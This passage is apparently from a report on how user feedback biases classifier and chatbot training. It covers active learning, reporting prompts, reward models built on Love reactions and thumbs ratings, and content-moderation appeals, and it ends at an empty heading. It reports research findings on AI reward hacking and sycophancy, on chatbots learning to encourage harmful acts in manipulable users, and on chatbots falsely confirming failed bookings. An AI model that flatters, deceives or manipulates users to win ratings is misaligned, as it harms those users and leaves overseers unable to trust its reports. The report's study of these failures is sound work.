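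These results support using models for large audits that people regularly check, but not replacing those people with models. A classifier trained on a model's labels will learn the model's systematic mistakes, just as it learns the mistakes that users share. Models can also miss things that only the user knows, such as whether an answer fixed the user's problem. Cost is still a limit. *Surrogate-Based Prevalence Measurement for Large-Scale A/B Testing* (2026) describes running a separate labeling job for every experiment as impractical on a platform with hundreds of experiments at once.

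### Asking where the classifier is unsure

The classifier already gets most of the items in a random audit right, so although they are necessary for measuring its accuracy, they are not very useful for training it. Active learning requests labels for items the classifier is uncertain about. For example, Microsoft's patent suggests requesting labels for messages that the filter rates close to 50% likely to be spam. Another common method is to train several models and request labels for the items they disagree on most.

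Active learning usually assumes that every request gets an answer. In *Active learning with biased non-response to label requests*, Robinson, Tax and colleagues (2023) used simulations on four artificial datasets to study what happens when many requests go unanswered. Each run started with two labeled items and requested ten more labels in each of 50 rounds, and on average a request had a 30% chance of being answered. In one version, the missing answers were spread randomly across all items. In another, they were concentrated in a region of the data where only one request in a thousand got an answer.

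When answers were missing at random across all items, the models learned more slowly but kept improving. When the missing answers were concentrated in one region, some models stopped improving and others got worse as they collected more data. Without labels from a region, a model's predictions there remain uncertain, so the system keeps requesting labels there and getting none. On a messaging service, this could happen with messages in a language whose speakers rarely respond to prompts.

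Robinson and colleagues' correction multiplies how informative a label would be by the probability of getting it. Suppose a label from a region where users rarely respond scores 0.9 for informativeness and has a 0.1% chance of arriving, while another scores 0.3 and has a 30% chance. Their expected values are 0.0009 and 0.09, so the system requests the second label. When the probability of a response is uncertain, the method uses an optimistic estimate so that it doesn't stop requesting labels from a group too early.

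They also tested the correction on records of 1.1 million users of Taobao, a Chinese shopping site. The model had to predict whether someone who clicked on a product would buy it, so a product that nobody clicked on produced no label. The simulation made 5,000 requests in each of 25 rounds and used the recorded clicks to determine which succeeded. The correction improved the model's AUC by up to 10% compared with ordinary active learning. Asking again about items that had received no answer barely helped.

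This result is probably optimistic because the researchers simulated predictions of who would click by adding errors to the actual clicks, whereas a real service has to predict responses before they happen. The improvement shrank as the researchers added more errors.

The correction also made the results worse on a U-shaped dataset. The rule that best separated the two classes among answered items was wrong for unanswered ones, and in the most extreme test it was backwards. The correction gets more labels by asking mostly where people answer, so it can make the training data even less representative. Robinson and colleagues also leave out cases where the chance of an answer depends on something the model can't observe. Labels from report buttons often have this problem, so the correction wouldn't be enough for them.

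Active learning labels are also poor for measuring accuracy, because items that the classifier is sure about may have no chance of being labelled. A service that wants both training data and a fair measurement should request labels for some randomly chosen items and analyse those labels separately.

### Asking at the right moment

A service can also make it easier to respond when something has just gone wrong. When Tinder, a dating app, detects harmful language in a message, it asks the recipient "Does This Bother You?" Tinder says that reports of inappropriate messages increased by 46% among people who had seen the prompt.

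This is the company's own early result, and an increase in reports could include more mistaken ones. How much the increase helps also depends on how often people reported inappropriate messages before. If they reported 5% of them, a 46% increase would raise the rate to only 7.3%, leaving about 93% unreported.

The prompt also appears only when the detector flags a message. Suppose recipients get 1,000 insults that the detector flags and 1,000 equally unpleasant messages that it misses. Without the prompt, they report 50 from each group. With it, they report 73 from the first group and still 50 from the second, so messages that the detector already flags make up a larger share of the new training data. Axios' *Tinder tries to curb offensive messages* (2021) reports that the detector behind a related prompt, which asks senders "Are you sure?", was trained on messages that users had reported.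 If both prompts rely on similar detectors, this could become a feedback loop. Tinder could reduce the effect by also showing recipients the prompt after a small random sample of other messages.

People may still decline to answer. Hinge's *What is Did This Bother You?* explains that the dating app's users can close a similar prompt and submit a report later. It also assures them that the other person won't find out how they responded, which may matter a lot to someone who is afraid of the sender. Asking more often won't help if people think reporting is useless. In The Conversation's *Tinder's new safety features won't prevent all types of abuse*, a researcher who interviewed women about the app writes that some had stopped reporting bad behaviour because Tinder failed to act. The interviews don't show how common this is, but they suggest that people are more likely to keep reporting if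 the platform acts on their reports.

### When should human review replace exploration?

The apple tasting methods described earlier count showing a user one bad item as no worse than withholding one good item. That is reasonable when the bad items are unwanted newsletters, but not when they are malware or death threats.

Suppose the messaging service's filter blocks 800 harmful messages a day, and the service delivers a random 1% of blocked messages to see what recipients do. About 8 harmful messages a day will reach people, or nearly 3,000 a year. If recipients report 5% of them, the service gets one useful report every two or three days. Trained reviewers could label all 8 messages each day without anyone receiving them. When the harm is serious or irreversible, delivering blocked messages to collect labels is therefore hard to justify, and the service should have people review a random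 sample instead. Even Microsoft's polling system checks messages for viruses before it sends them to voters.

Human reviewers have to look at disturbing material, and when they audit a random sample of private messages, they mostly read strangers' innocent conversations. Meta leaves private conversations on Messenger and Instagram Direct out of its prevalence figures, which protects users' privacy but means the figures don't cover threats or harassment in those conversations. Polling recipients avoids showing their messages to strangers and works well for mail that is merely annoying. For more dangerous messages, a service could ask users in advance whether reviewers may read a small random sample of what it blocks, although the people who agree may not be typical.

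Polls and prompts also take up users' time. If each of Hotmail's votes in 2007 took ten seconds, the volunteers together spent about 120 hours a day voting. A daily limit keeps the burden on each person small, but people who are asked too often may start closing every prompt without reading it.

Human review can replace exploration only if a reviewer can recognise the right answer. An expert can usually identify malware by examining it, but can't tell whether a refused applicant would have repaid a loan. A lender therefore still has to explore, but it can limit its losses by keeping the exploratory loans small. A hospital usually can't withhold an effective treatment just to learn which patients would have deteriorated without it, so it has to rely on older records or on differences in how doctors already treat similar patients.

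## What happens when language models are trained on user reactions?

A reward model scores a language model's answers, and developers use the scores to change what the language model writes next. A bias in the labels can therefore change the answers themselves as well as their scores. A spam filter, by contrast, sorts messages that other people wrote.

### How a bias in labels becomes behaviour

A reward model trained on user reactions is much like the other classifiers in this report. Its items are chatbot answers, its labels record whether each answer got a reaction such as a thumbs up, and its score estimates the chance that a new answer will get one. Developers have the language model answer many prompts, score the answers with the reward model, and adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. This is a form of reinforcement learning.

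Suppose users are equally satisfied with answers that end in a farewell and answers that end in a question, but are more likely to react when they have finished the conversation. As a result, 0.2% of answers ending in a farewell get a heart, compared with 0.1% of answers ending in a question. A reward model that counts a missing reaction as zero will correctly predict that answers ending in a farewell get more hearts, and will score them higher.

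For each prompt, the developers generate four answers, keep the one with the highest score, and train the language model to imitate it. If 1% of answers originally end in a farewell, about 4% of the answers they keep will, because answers with a farewell always score higher than answers without one. If the language model imitates the kept answers perfectly, repeating the process raises the share to 15%, 47% and 92% over the next three rounds, without making users any more satisfied.

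The same thing would happen with rates of 0.11% and 0.10%, given enough data to learn the difference, because choosing the best of four uses only the order of the scores. Developers limit the drift by penalising the language model for moving too far from its original behaviour, and by adding other reward models, such as one for helpfulness. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model raises its score in a way its developers didn't intend.

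### Meta's experiment with Love reactions

Users of the Meta AI chatbot can hold a finger on an answer and choose a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to get more of these reactions.

Only about 0.1% of the chatbot's answers received a Love reaction. The researchers labeled those answers 1 and all others 0, including answers that got no reaction at all. A million randomly chosen answers would have included only about 1,000 positive examples, so the researchers raised the share of positives to 10%, or 100,000 in a million. Raising the share inflates the classifier's scores but should leave their order unchanged.

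They chose Love reactions partly because users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week. A rise of 10 percentage points in the share of answers that a user loved went with 8% higher odds of returning. But 10 points is 100 times the Love rate of 0.1%. If the same relationship held for small changes, raising the rate by 28%, or 0.028 points, would raise the odds of returning by only about 0.02%.

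The researchers then trained three versions of a chatbot based on Llama 3, Meta's language model. In every version, the reward models trained on experts' judgements had weights of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety. Only the weight on Love reactions differed. In a live test, each version answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
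| Weight on Love reactions | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in Love reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Wrongly refused test prompts | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

With a million prompts each, the baseline, moderate and aggressive versions would get roughly 1,000, 1,097 and 1,280 Love reactions. The 95% confidence interval for the gain over the baseline runs from under 1% to almost 19% for the moderate version, and from about 19% to 37% for the aggressive one. These intervals assume that prompts are independent. Some users probably give many Love reactions and most give none, so the real uncertainty is larger.

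Han and colleagues describe the drop in helpfulness as 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive one. These percentages are hard to interpret because the score's zero point is arbitrary, so only differences between scores are meaningful. If one answer scores d points above another, the reward model estimates the chance that an expert would prefer it as 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ). The aggressive version scored 0.25 points below the baseline, which gives an estimated 56% chance that an expert would prefer the baseline's answer. The moderate version's 0.07-point gap gives about 52%. By this measure, the losses are real but modest. Han and colleagues write in their introduction that the training maintained helpfulness and safety, which overstates how well the aggressive version did.

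Part of the safety problem came from the labels. Users rarely love a refusal, even a correct one, so the reward model sometimes gave valid refusals low scores. The researchers tried to filter out such examples with a small safety classifier, but this helped only marginally, so they kept the examples and relied on the separate safety reward to compensate. The reward model was also poor at telling factual answers from false ones, and Han and colleagues concluded that it was probably useful only for improving tone.

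The answers became more cheerful, and Love reactions rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. But the aggressive version overused closings such as "bye, sending love!" and sometimes answered gibberish with repeated goodbyes. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a Love reaction, because people often used the heart to end a conversation.

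If messages saying "bye" stayed twice as likely to get a heart, raising their share from 0.72% to 2.8% would increase Love reactions by only about 2%, so the rest of the 28% increase must have come from other changes, such as tone. Some of these changes also encouraged users to end the conversation, since both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

The reward model had looked very reliable beforehand. When the researchers used it to score ten earlier chatbot versions' answers to the same 10,000 prompts, the average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in Love reactions in live tests. However, developers had not optimised any of those versions for Love reactions, so the correlation couldn't show what would happen once a language model was trained to raise the score. The average score rose by 18% for the moderate version and 33% for the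 aggressive one, so it overestimated both gains in Love reactions but put them in the right order. The reward model was still fairly good at predicting Love reactions, even though the answers that received more of them were less helpful.

Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe a more cautious way to use reactions in training the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They trained models to predict several reactions, including Love reactions and whether the user would send another message within ten minutes. But they found this data noisy even after extensive filtering, so they based their main reward on trained annotators' comparisons of pairs of answers. In the end they kept only the predictions of another message and of a thumbs up, which they used to select training examples. They call using such signals for reinforcement learning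 an open research question.

Seven of the eight released versions increased engagement, by up to 19.4% on one measure. This shows that developers can get people to use a chatbot more while relying mainly on annotators, but not that people were better off for using it more. Rewarding answers when the user is predicted to send another message also creates a bias toward answers that prolong a conversation, whereas rewarding Love reactions favors answers that end one.

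### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on Sunday, 27 April, to reduce the problem, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

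OpenAI published two explanations. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that the update focused too much on short-term feedback and didn't fully account for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. According to the longer account of 2 May, which is more cautious about the cause, the update combined several changes, including an additional reward based on thumbs up and thumbs down, better use of ChatGPT's memory of its users, and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but together they may have made the model more sycophantic. OpenAI believes the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

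This episode does not prove that thumbs-up data made ChatGPT sycophantic. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and neither account gives the weight on the new reward or compares the update with a version trained without that reward. Meta's experiment is better evidence about cause and effect because the versions differed only in the weight on Love reactions, although the harm it found was much milder.

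The model did well in OpenAI's offline evaluations, and the small number of users who tried it in a live test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. None of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk internally and had researchers working on related problems. The company decided the users' positive response outweighed the testers' unease, a decision it now says was wrong.

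OpenAI's live tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The update had been trained partly on thumbs ratings, so a good result in the live test was weak evidence that it was an improvement. If users give a thumbs up to flattery, a model that flatters them will score well in both training and the live test.

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process, to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, and to block releases over concerns about behaviour even when live tests look good. It also planned an optional early testing phase for users who want to give feedback. This could reveal problems sooner, but people who volunteer to test a chatbot may be even less typical of its users than those who click its feedback buttons.

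### Do users prefer flattery?

Thumbs data could favour flattery even if users on the whole don't. Suppose a chatbot gives 10,000 flattering answers and 10,000 frank ones, and 75% of the ratings for the flattering answers are thumbs up, compared with 60% for the frank ones. There are at least two ways this could happen:

- Users are satisfied with 60% of both kinds of answer. Satisfied users rate 2% of the flattering answers but only 1% of the frank ones, and dissatisfied users always rate 1%. The flattering answers get 120 thumbs up and 40 down, and the frank ones get 60 up and 40 down.
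- Users are satisfied with 75% of the flattering answers and 60% of the frank ones, and always rate 1%. The flattering answers get 75 thumbs up and 25 down, and the frank ones again get 60 up and 40 down.

A model trained on user reactions may learn to flatter because the users who respond are unrepresentative, or because users in general prefer flattery when they read it. Asking a random sample of users would reveal the first problem, but if users in general prefer flattery, a representative sample would give the same result. OpenAI's accounts don't distinguish between these two causes.

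*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) concerns the second case. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) It treats sycophancy as a feature of people's preferences rather than a failure of the reward model, and finds that training can amplify sycophancy even when the reward model has learned from unlimited data. It also derives a correction to the reward, but this part is purely theoretical. If the analysis is right, better sampling won't be enough to prevent this, and developers will have to decide that some answers people like are bad.

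People may also like an answer at first and regret it later. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. They focused on conversations that could distort people's beliefs, replace their moral judgements with Claude's, or lead them to hand over important personal decisions. For example, a user might ask what to text a partner and send Claude's wording unchanged. They call this risk "disempowerment potential" because a transcript often can't show whether any harm followed.

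To measure how common this was, Claude classified 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Moderate or severe cases of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in less than 1% of those about software.

The evidence on what users liked comes from a different sample, of more than 500,000 interactions that users chose to rate between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three kinds of risk, conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential had a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share was also above average when users appeared to have adopted false beliefs, but well below average when users had acted on Claude's advice, or adopted its moral judgements, in ways that went against their own values.

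The difference is probably due to whether users notice the harm. The researchers often identified harmful actions because users expressed regret, such as by writing that a message Claude had drafted "wasn't me". Someone who has come to believe a conspiracy theory usually doesn't know anything is wrong. A reward model trained on these ratings could learn to penalize the harms users notice while rewarding those they don't.

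These results have the usual problem that people chose whether to respond. Those who enjoy an emotional conversation might be especially likely to rate it, which would raise the share of thumbs up even if users in general didn't prefer such conversations. Each rating also covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a less compliant one. The pattern held within individual subject areas, so more generous ratings for personal conversations than for technical ones don't fully explain it.

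Self-selection also makes it harder to interpret the rise over the year in the share of rated conversations with disempowerment potential. Sharma and colleagues point out that this share could rise if basic failures became rarer. Suppose that out of 1,000 ratings, 500 concern basic failures and 50 concern conversations with disempowerment potential. If better models halve the number of ratings about failures, the share with disempowerment potential rises from 5% to 6.7%, although there are still 50 of them.

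Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They used it to select the best of up to 32 answers to each of 360 artificial prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers. Selecting from more answers didn't substantially change the share of selected answers that were disempowering. This reward model therefore didn't favour such answers, as the raw ratings appeared to, but it didn't select against them either.

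### Learning which users to mislead

If different people reward different answers, training can teach a chatbot to treat them differently instead of using one style for everyone. This is possible because a chatbot can often infer a lot about the person it is talking to.

Suppose 98% of users approve of frank advice about drug use, and 2% approve only of encouragement. A chatbot that always gives frank advice pleases the first group, but one that can also identify the other 2% and encourage them pleases everyone. Training for approval therefore favours the second chatbot, even though the two behave the same way in 98% of conversations. The incentive is stronger if the 2% also rate answers more often than other users. If they do so five times as often, they supply about 9% of the ratings.

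Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether this happens. They used a small, safety-trained version of Llama 3 and had other language models play the users and rate its answers. They trained the model on separate good and bad ratings, as a service with thumbs buttons would have to, and repeated the cycle of conversation, rating and training several times.

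In one setting, users told a chatbot acting as a therapist that they were tempted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs. The researchers made some users "gameable", meaning that they gave good ratings to answers that encouraged the harmful act. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage those users and continued to give appropriate advice to the rest. In most of these experiments, the descriptions of gameable users hinted that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, but the result didn't depend on that particular clue.

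In another setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket with a tool that always failed, and the user couldn't see the error. Admitting the failure tended to get bad ratings, so the chatbot learned to tell users that the booking had succeeded. The researchers then used a second language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the false confirmations, but the chatbot instead learned to talk users out of booking, which is harder to detect.

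Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, although no version of it worked well in every setting. Adding ordinary safety examples was less effective in the therapy setting, even when they made up 75% of the training data. They did improve the chatbot's results on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, so the tests could have given developers false confidence. In the therapy setting with 2% gameable users, those tests couldn't distinguish the trained chatbot from the original.

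A random audit is more likely to find such behaviour because it uses real conversations. By the rule of 3/n, reviewers who read 150 random therapy conversations would have a 95% chance of including at least one with a gameable user. If therapy conversations make up only 1% of a chatbot's traffic, reviewers sampling from all traffic would have to read 15,000 conversations for the same chance. They would also have to recognise the harm, which is easier with praise for drug use than with subtle discouragement from booking a flight.

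These experiments involved no real users. Williams and colleagues decided how gameable users would rate each kind of answer, so the results show how training on such ratings can affect a chatbot, not how many people give them. The models were small by today's standards and were trained mainly to optimise user ratings, which commercial developers usually combine with other rewards. However, the researchers got similar results with several other models, including one more than three times the size. The results are a good reason to check how a chatbot treats different groups of users, but they don't show whether any deployed chatbot has learned to mislead some of them.

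### Feedback in users' own words

A developer can't tell from a thumbs down what was wrong with a response. A user who asks for a chart and then writes that the vertical axis needs a label gives the developer much more information, without pressing a button. Researchers disagree about how useful such messages are for improving language models.

Liu and colleagues tried to detect this feedback automatically and missed most of it. They also tested whether the feedback helps improve answers. They collected chatbot answers that had drawn complaints and had GPT-4o-mini write two replacements for each. The model was given the complaint for one replacement and only the user's original request for the other. A reward model then chose between the two. In conversations from a site where people compare chatbots, the replacement informed by the complaint won only 48% of the time when the reward model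 was also given the complaint, and 19% when it was given only the original request.

The 19% isn't very surprising, because an answer that meets an unstated wish can look odd to a judge who doesn't know about the wish. The 48% is a bigger problem for anyone hoping to train on complaints, because it suggests GPT-4o-mini did about as well without the complaints.

Liu and colleagues then trained two older, small language models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on 20,000 replacements of each kind. They tested the trained models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 fairly short questions, and on 500 longer, harder requests from WildBench. The table shows the scores for models trained on everyday ChatGPT conversations. Higher scores are better, and the two tests use different scales.

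| Model and test | Trained without the complaints | Trained with the complaints |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vicuna, MT-Bench | 6.38 | 6.86 |
| Mistral, MT-Bench | 5.77 | 6.32 |
| Vicuna, WildBench | 27.97 | 23.38 |
| Mistral, WildBench | 51.66 | 31.80 |

Training on the complaints improved results on the short questions but worsened them on the long ones. With conversations from the comparison site, the gains on MT-Bench were smaller or absent, and scores on WildBench again fell. As one explanation, Liu and colleagues suggest that training on complaints teaches a model to guess at unstated wishes, which is a mistake when the request already states everything the user wants. They also tried using only whether feedback was positive or negative, as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button would record it, and again found mixed results. Much of the improvement over the original models came from imitating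 GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that the feedback is useful and that the usual way of evaluating it is flawed. In their main experiment, they had Gemini 3 Flash insert one error at a time, such as a reversed cause and effect or a missing essential step, into answers to 500 difficult questions. This produced 2,000 faulty answers, along with simulated user complaints. Gemini 3 Flash and the much smaller Qwen3-8B then tried to improve each answer, with and without the complaint, and a judge checked whether they had fixed the error. The researchers repeated the test with 1,000 real complaints.

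| Model and data | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Flash, inserted errors | 86% | 96% |
| Qwen3-8B, inserted errors | 49% | 81% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, real complaints | 70% | 89% |
| Qwen3-8B, real complaints | 26% | 53% |

(For Qwen3-8B, the paper's text gives 43% and 78% for inserted errors, while its tables give the figures above. The gain is large either way.)

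In another test, the simulated user said only that the answer was wrong, which conveys about as much as a thumbs down. Gemini then fixed about 3 percentage points more errors than with no feedback, and Qwen about 10 points more. With a full explanation, each model's gain was roughly three times as large.

Next, a stronger model chose the better of the two improved answers, as the reward model had in Liu and colleagues' study. On the real complaints, it more often chose the answers written without feedback. Even when only the answer written with feedback had fixed the problem, the stronger model chose that answer just 34% of the time for Gemini and 54% for Qwen. Further tests suggested that it gave too much weight to style, and that models are worse at judging errors they couldn't have fixed unaided.

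The evidence for real complaints is weaker than these figures suggest. The judge counted an answer as fixed if it did what the complaint asked for, which favours the model that had read the complaint. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the judge's agreement with human reviewers was 0.81 on inserted errors but only 0.24 on real complaints. Human reviewers found whole answers too difficult to compare, so nobody has checked how often people would agree with the judge on those comparisons.

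Both studies could be largely right. A complaint helps a model repair the answer that prompted it, and a judge that looks for general quality may miss the repair. This could explain why complaints won only 48% of comparisons in the earlier study. It explains the losses on WildBench less convincingly, because the trained models there answered new requests, with no earlier complaint for the judge to overlook. Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect their findings to carry over to training, but they didn't train any models. An experiment would have to confirm this, preferably by testing trained models on tasks whose answers a person or a program can check.

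### Coding tools

Coding tools get far more labels than chatbots. When Cursor suggests an edit, the programmer either presses Tab to accept it or keeps typing, so nearly every displayed suggestion gets a response. Silence is also more informative than in a chatbot, because a programmer who ignores a suggestion at the cursor has probably seen it.

The tool still chooses when to make a suggestion, so its acceptance rate can rise without programmers accepting more suggestions. Jain reports that Cursor's 2025 model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. These changes almost cancel out, since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. If the old model displayed 1,000 suggestions and programmers accepted 250, the new one would display 790 in the same situations and programmers would accept about 253. Unwanted suggestions would fall from 750 to 537. This would be an improvement, because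 programmers would get about as much useful code as before with many fewer interruptions, but they wouldn't get 28% more of it.

To get labels for the suggestions that the new model withholds, Cursor would have to display a few of them. This kind of exploration does little harm, because an unwanted suggestion takes only a moment of a programmer's time. If the model withheld suggestions for half of its 400 million daily requests, displaying one in 10,000 of those suggestions would give Cursor about 20,000 labels a day.

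Acceptance also doesn't measure how much a suggestion helped. With the rewards in Jain's example (0.75 points for an acceptance, −0.25 for a rejection), a suggestion that closes a bracket and has a 90% chance of acceptance averages 0.65 points. A suggestion that would save five minutes of work but has a 40% chance of acceptance averages only 0.15. A model trained on this reward would learn to choose the bracket.

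Composer, Cursor's coding agent, makes larger changes. In 2026, Jackson and colleagues described labels for it that are closer to what programmers care about, such as whether its edits remain in the code. These labels are still imperfect, since an edit with a hidden bug will remain until somebody notices the bug. An agent could also reduce its failures by avoiding difficult edits, for example by asking the user another question, because there would be nothing to undo. Developers could discourage this by penalising unfinished tasks, but they would need a reliable label for whether a task was finished.

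## Where do safety classifiers get their labels once they are in use?

A safety classifier can block or pass an item that is either harmful or harmless, so there are four possible outcomes. Who sees each outcome, and whether they have a reason to report it, depends on the service the classifier protects. The table compares the hypothetical messaging service with a chatbot whose users sometimes ask for help with something harmful, such as writing a scam.

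| Outcome | Filter on a messaging service | Classifier guarding a chatbot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful, passed | The recipient sees the message and may report it | The user gets the help they wanted and stays silent |
| Harmless, blocked | The recipient sees nothing, but the sender may complain if they find out | The user sees a refusal and has good reason to complain |
| Harmful, blocked | The recipient sees nothing, but the sender may complain falsely | The user sees a refusal and may complain falsely |
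| Harmless, passed | The recipient reads the message and has nothing to report | The user gets an answer and has nothing to report |

The target of a threat that the messaging filter misses will see it and may well want to report it. But when the chatbot's classifier misses a harmful request, often the only person who sees the answer is the user who asked for it, who is unlikely to report it. Developers therefore hear about wrongful refusals much more often than about harmful answers. The feedback on BlenderBot fits this pattern, since users who seemed to be provoking the chatbot flagged a much smaller share of its inappropriate messages than other users did.

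### Tuning a threshold on complaints

Suppose the chatbot gets 100,000 requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. Of the users it wrongly refuses, 5% complain, and nobody reports a harmful answer. The table shows what happens as the developers raise the threshold for blocking a request:

| Threshold | Harmless requests blocked | Complaints | Harmful requests passed | Reports of harmful answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
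| Low | 1,000 | 50 | 10 | 0 |
| Medium | 200 | 10 | 30 | 0 |
| High | 20 | 1 | 70 | 0 |
| Blocks nothing | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

Each time the developers raise the threshold, complaints fall and reports stay at zero. A classifier that blocks nothing would look best on these two figures alone. Retraining also leads to less blocking if every complaint becomes a "harmless" label and no user supplies a "harmful" one, and a reward model that penalises refusals strengthens this effect. By contrast, a messaging filter tuned only on recipients' reports would come to block too much.

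This argument leaves out people who complain after the classifier has correctly blocked them. Suppose that at the low threshold, 20 of the 90 users whose harmful requests were blocked complain, in addition to the 50 complaints from users who were wrongly blocked. If the service believes everyone, 29% of its new "harmless" labels are wrong, and the drift towards permissiveness speeds up. If reviewers check each complaint, the service gains 20 confirmed examples of harm, which slows the drift. But even perfect reviewers would not find the 10 harmful requests that got through, because every complaint is about a blocked request.

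The argument also leaves out victims who weren't part of the conversation. Someone who receives a scam a chatbot helped write may report it to their email provider or bank, but they rarely know that a chatbot was involved, let alone which conversation it came from. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes user reporting alongside the company's own detection for services the law covers, but such reporting helps only if the victim knows which company to contact.

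Users may well complain when they are the ones harmed, for example when a coding agent deletes their files or a chatbot sends them sexual content they didn't ask for. The bias towards permissiveness is therefore strongest for deliberate misuse.

### Appeals on large platforms

Other people can see what a user posts on a social network, so the platform hears about violations it missed as well as content it wrongly removed. Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) gives figures for the European Union, where the Digital Services Act requires platforms to handle complaints about their moderation decisions. In the first half of 2025, Meta removed 23.8 million posts, comments and other unpaid items from Facebook, 81% of them automatically. People whose content it had removed filed 2.25 million complaints, and it restored 786,000 items. People who had reported content that Meta left up filed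 another 1.94 million, which led to 190,000 removals. A chatbot gets very few complaints about violations it missed.

The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed to them since the Digital Services Act took effect. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* calculates a reversal rate of 39% for the second half of 2025 from the platforms' official filings. The rate was 9.6% for YouTube, 46% for TikTok and 93.5% for SHEIN, an online shop.

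It would be a mistake to read these as error rates. People who believe a decision was wrong are more likely to appeal, and how much more likely varies with the type of content. Meta's figures for two types of removal show how misleading the share of successful appeals can be:

| Reason for removal | Items removed | Share appealed | Share of appeals that succeeded | Share of all removals restored |
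| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cybersecurity | 1,577,212 | 2.6% | 94% | 2.5% |
| Hateful conduct | 923,388 | 21% | 12% | 2.5% |

Judged by successful appeals, Meta's cybersecurity removals look almost eight times as bad as its removals for hateful conduct. Yet it restored the same share of both. People seldom appealed cybersecurity removals, but when they did, they nearly always won. (Some complaints concern removals from an earlier period, so all of these percentages are approximate.)

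Many people don't appeal, so the share of removals that Meta restored isn't the error rate either. Across all types of content, 35% of appeals succeeded and Meta restored 3.3% of removals. Even if its reviewers decided every appeal correctly, the error rate could be anywhere from 3.3% to 94%. It would be 3.3% if everyone with a valid complaint appealed, and 94% if everyone who didn't appeal also had a valid complaint.

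An audit can narrow this range. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), more than 90% of removals on Facebook worldwide were correct. If exactly 90% of the European removals were correct and reviewers made no mistakes on appeal, then 2.38 million removals were wrong, and appeals reversed a third of them. People also appealed about 7% of the correct removals. On these assumptions, a wrong removal was about five times as likely to be appealed as a correct one, and the 35% success rate of appeals was more than three times the error rate for all removals.

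Meta also publishes an "automation overturn rate", the share of automated actions that it later reversed, which was 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram combined. Meta warns that a reversal doesn't always mean the original decision was wrong, and that some errors are never reversed. For Facebook posts, the rate ranged from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese. The classifiers may be less accurate in some languages, but speakers of those languages may also be more willing to appeal, or reviewers may be more willing to accept their appeals.

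Changes in one service's appeals can still be a useful warning. In 2020, when YouTube had fewer human reviewers, it chose to remove more videos automatically. MyJoyOnline, a news site, reports that appeals rose from 165,941 to 325,439 and the share of videos reinstated rose from about 25% to 50%. If those percentages apply to all the appeals, the number of reinstated videos roughly quadrupled. This is hard to explain without a large increase in wrongful removals, which YouTube had expected. Complaints could also help a service notice a sudden fault, such as the bug that Meta says briefly more than doubled its false positives in late 2025.

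### Are the decisions on appeal correct?

A service that trains on appeals also needs the second decision to be more accurate than the first. Outside bodies that review disputes offer a limited check. According to the European Commission, they reviewed over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025 and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of closed cases. In the year to March 2026, one of these bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, disagreed with platforms in 59% of the cases where it could review the content. Maynard calculates that 85.5% of all out-of-court decisions in the second half of 2025 went against the platform.

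These rates come from a small and unusual group of cases. There was about one out-of-court dispute for every 3,000 complaints that the platforms decided themselves, and people probably pursued the cases they thought were strongest. The rates therefore don't measure how often platforms decide appeals wrongly, but they show that a decision that survives an appeal isn't necessarily a correct label.

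False appeals are also common enough that platforms punish them. Maynard counts 1.65 million suspensions for "manifestly unfounded" complaints in the same half-year, compared with 438 for unfounded reports of other people's content. YouTube imposed 92% of the suspensions for unfounded complaints, so the total may reflect one company's policy more than how users generally behave. The platforms also decide which complaints are unfounded.

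### Appeals at an AI company

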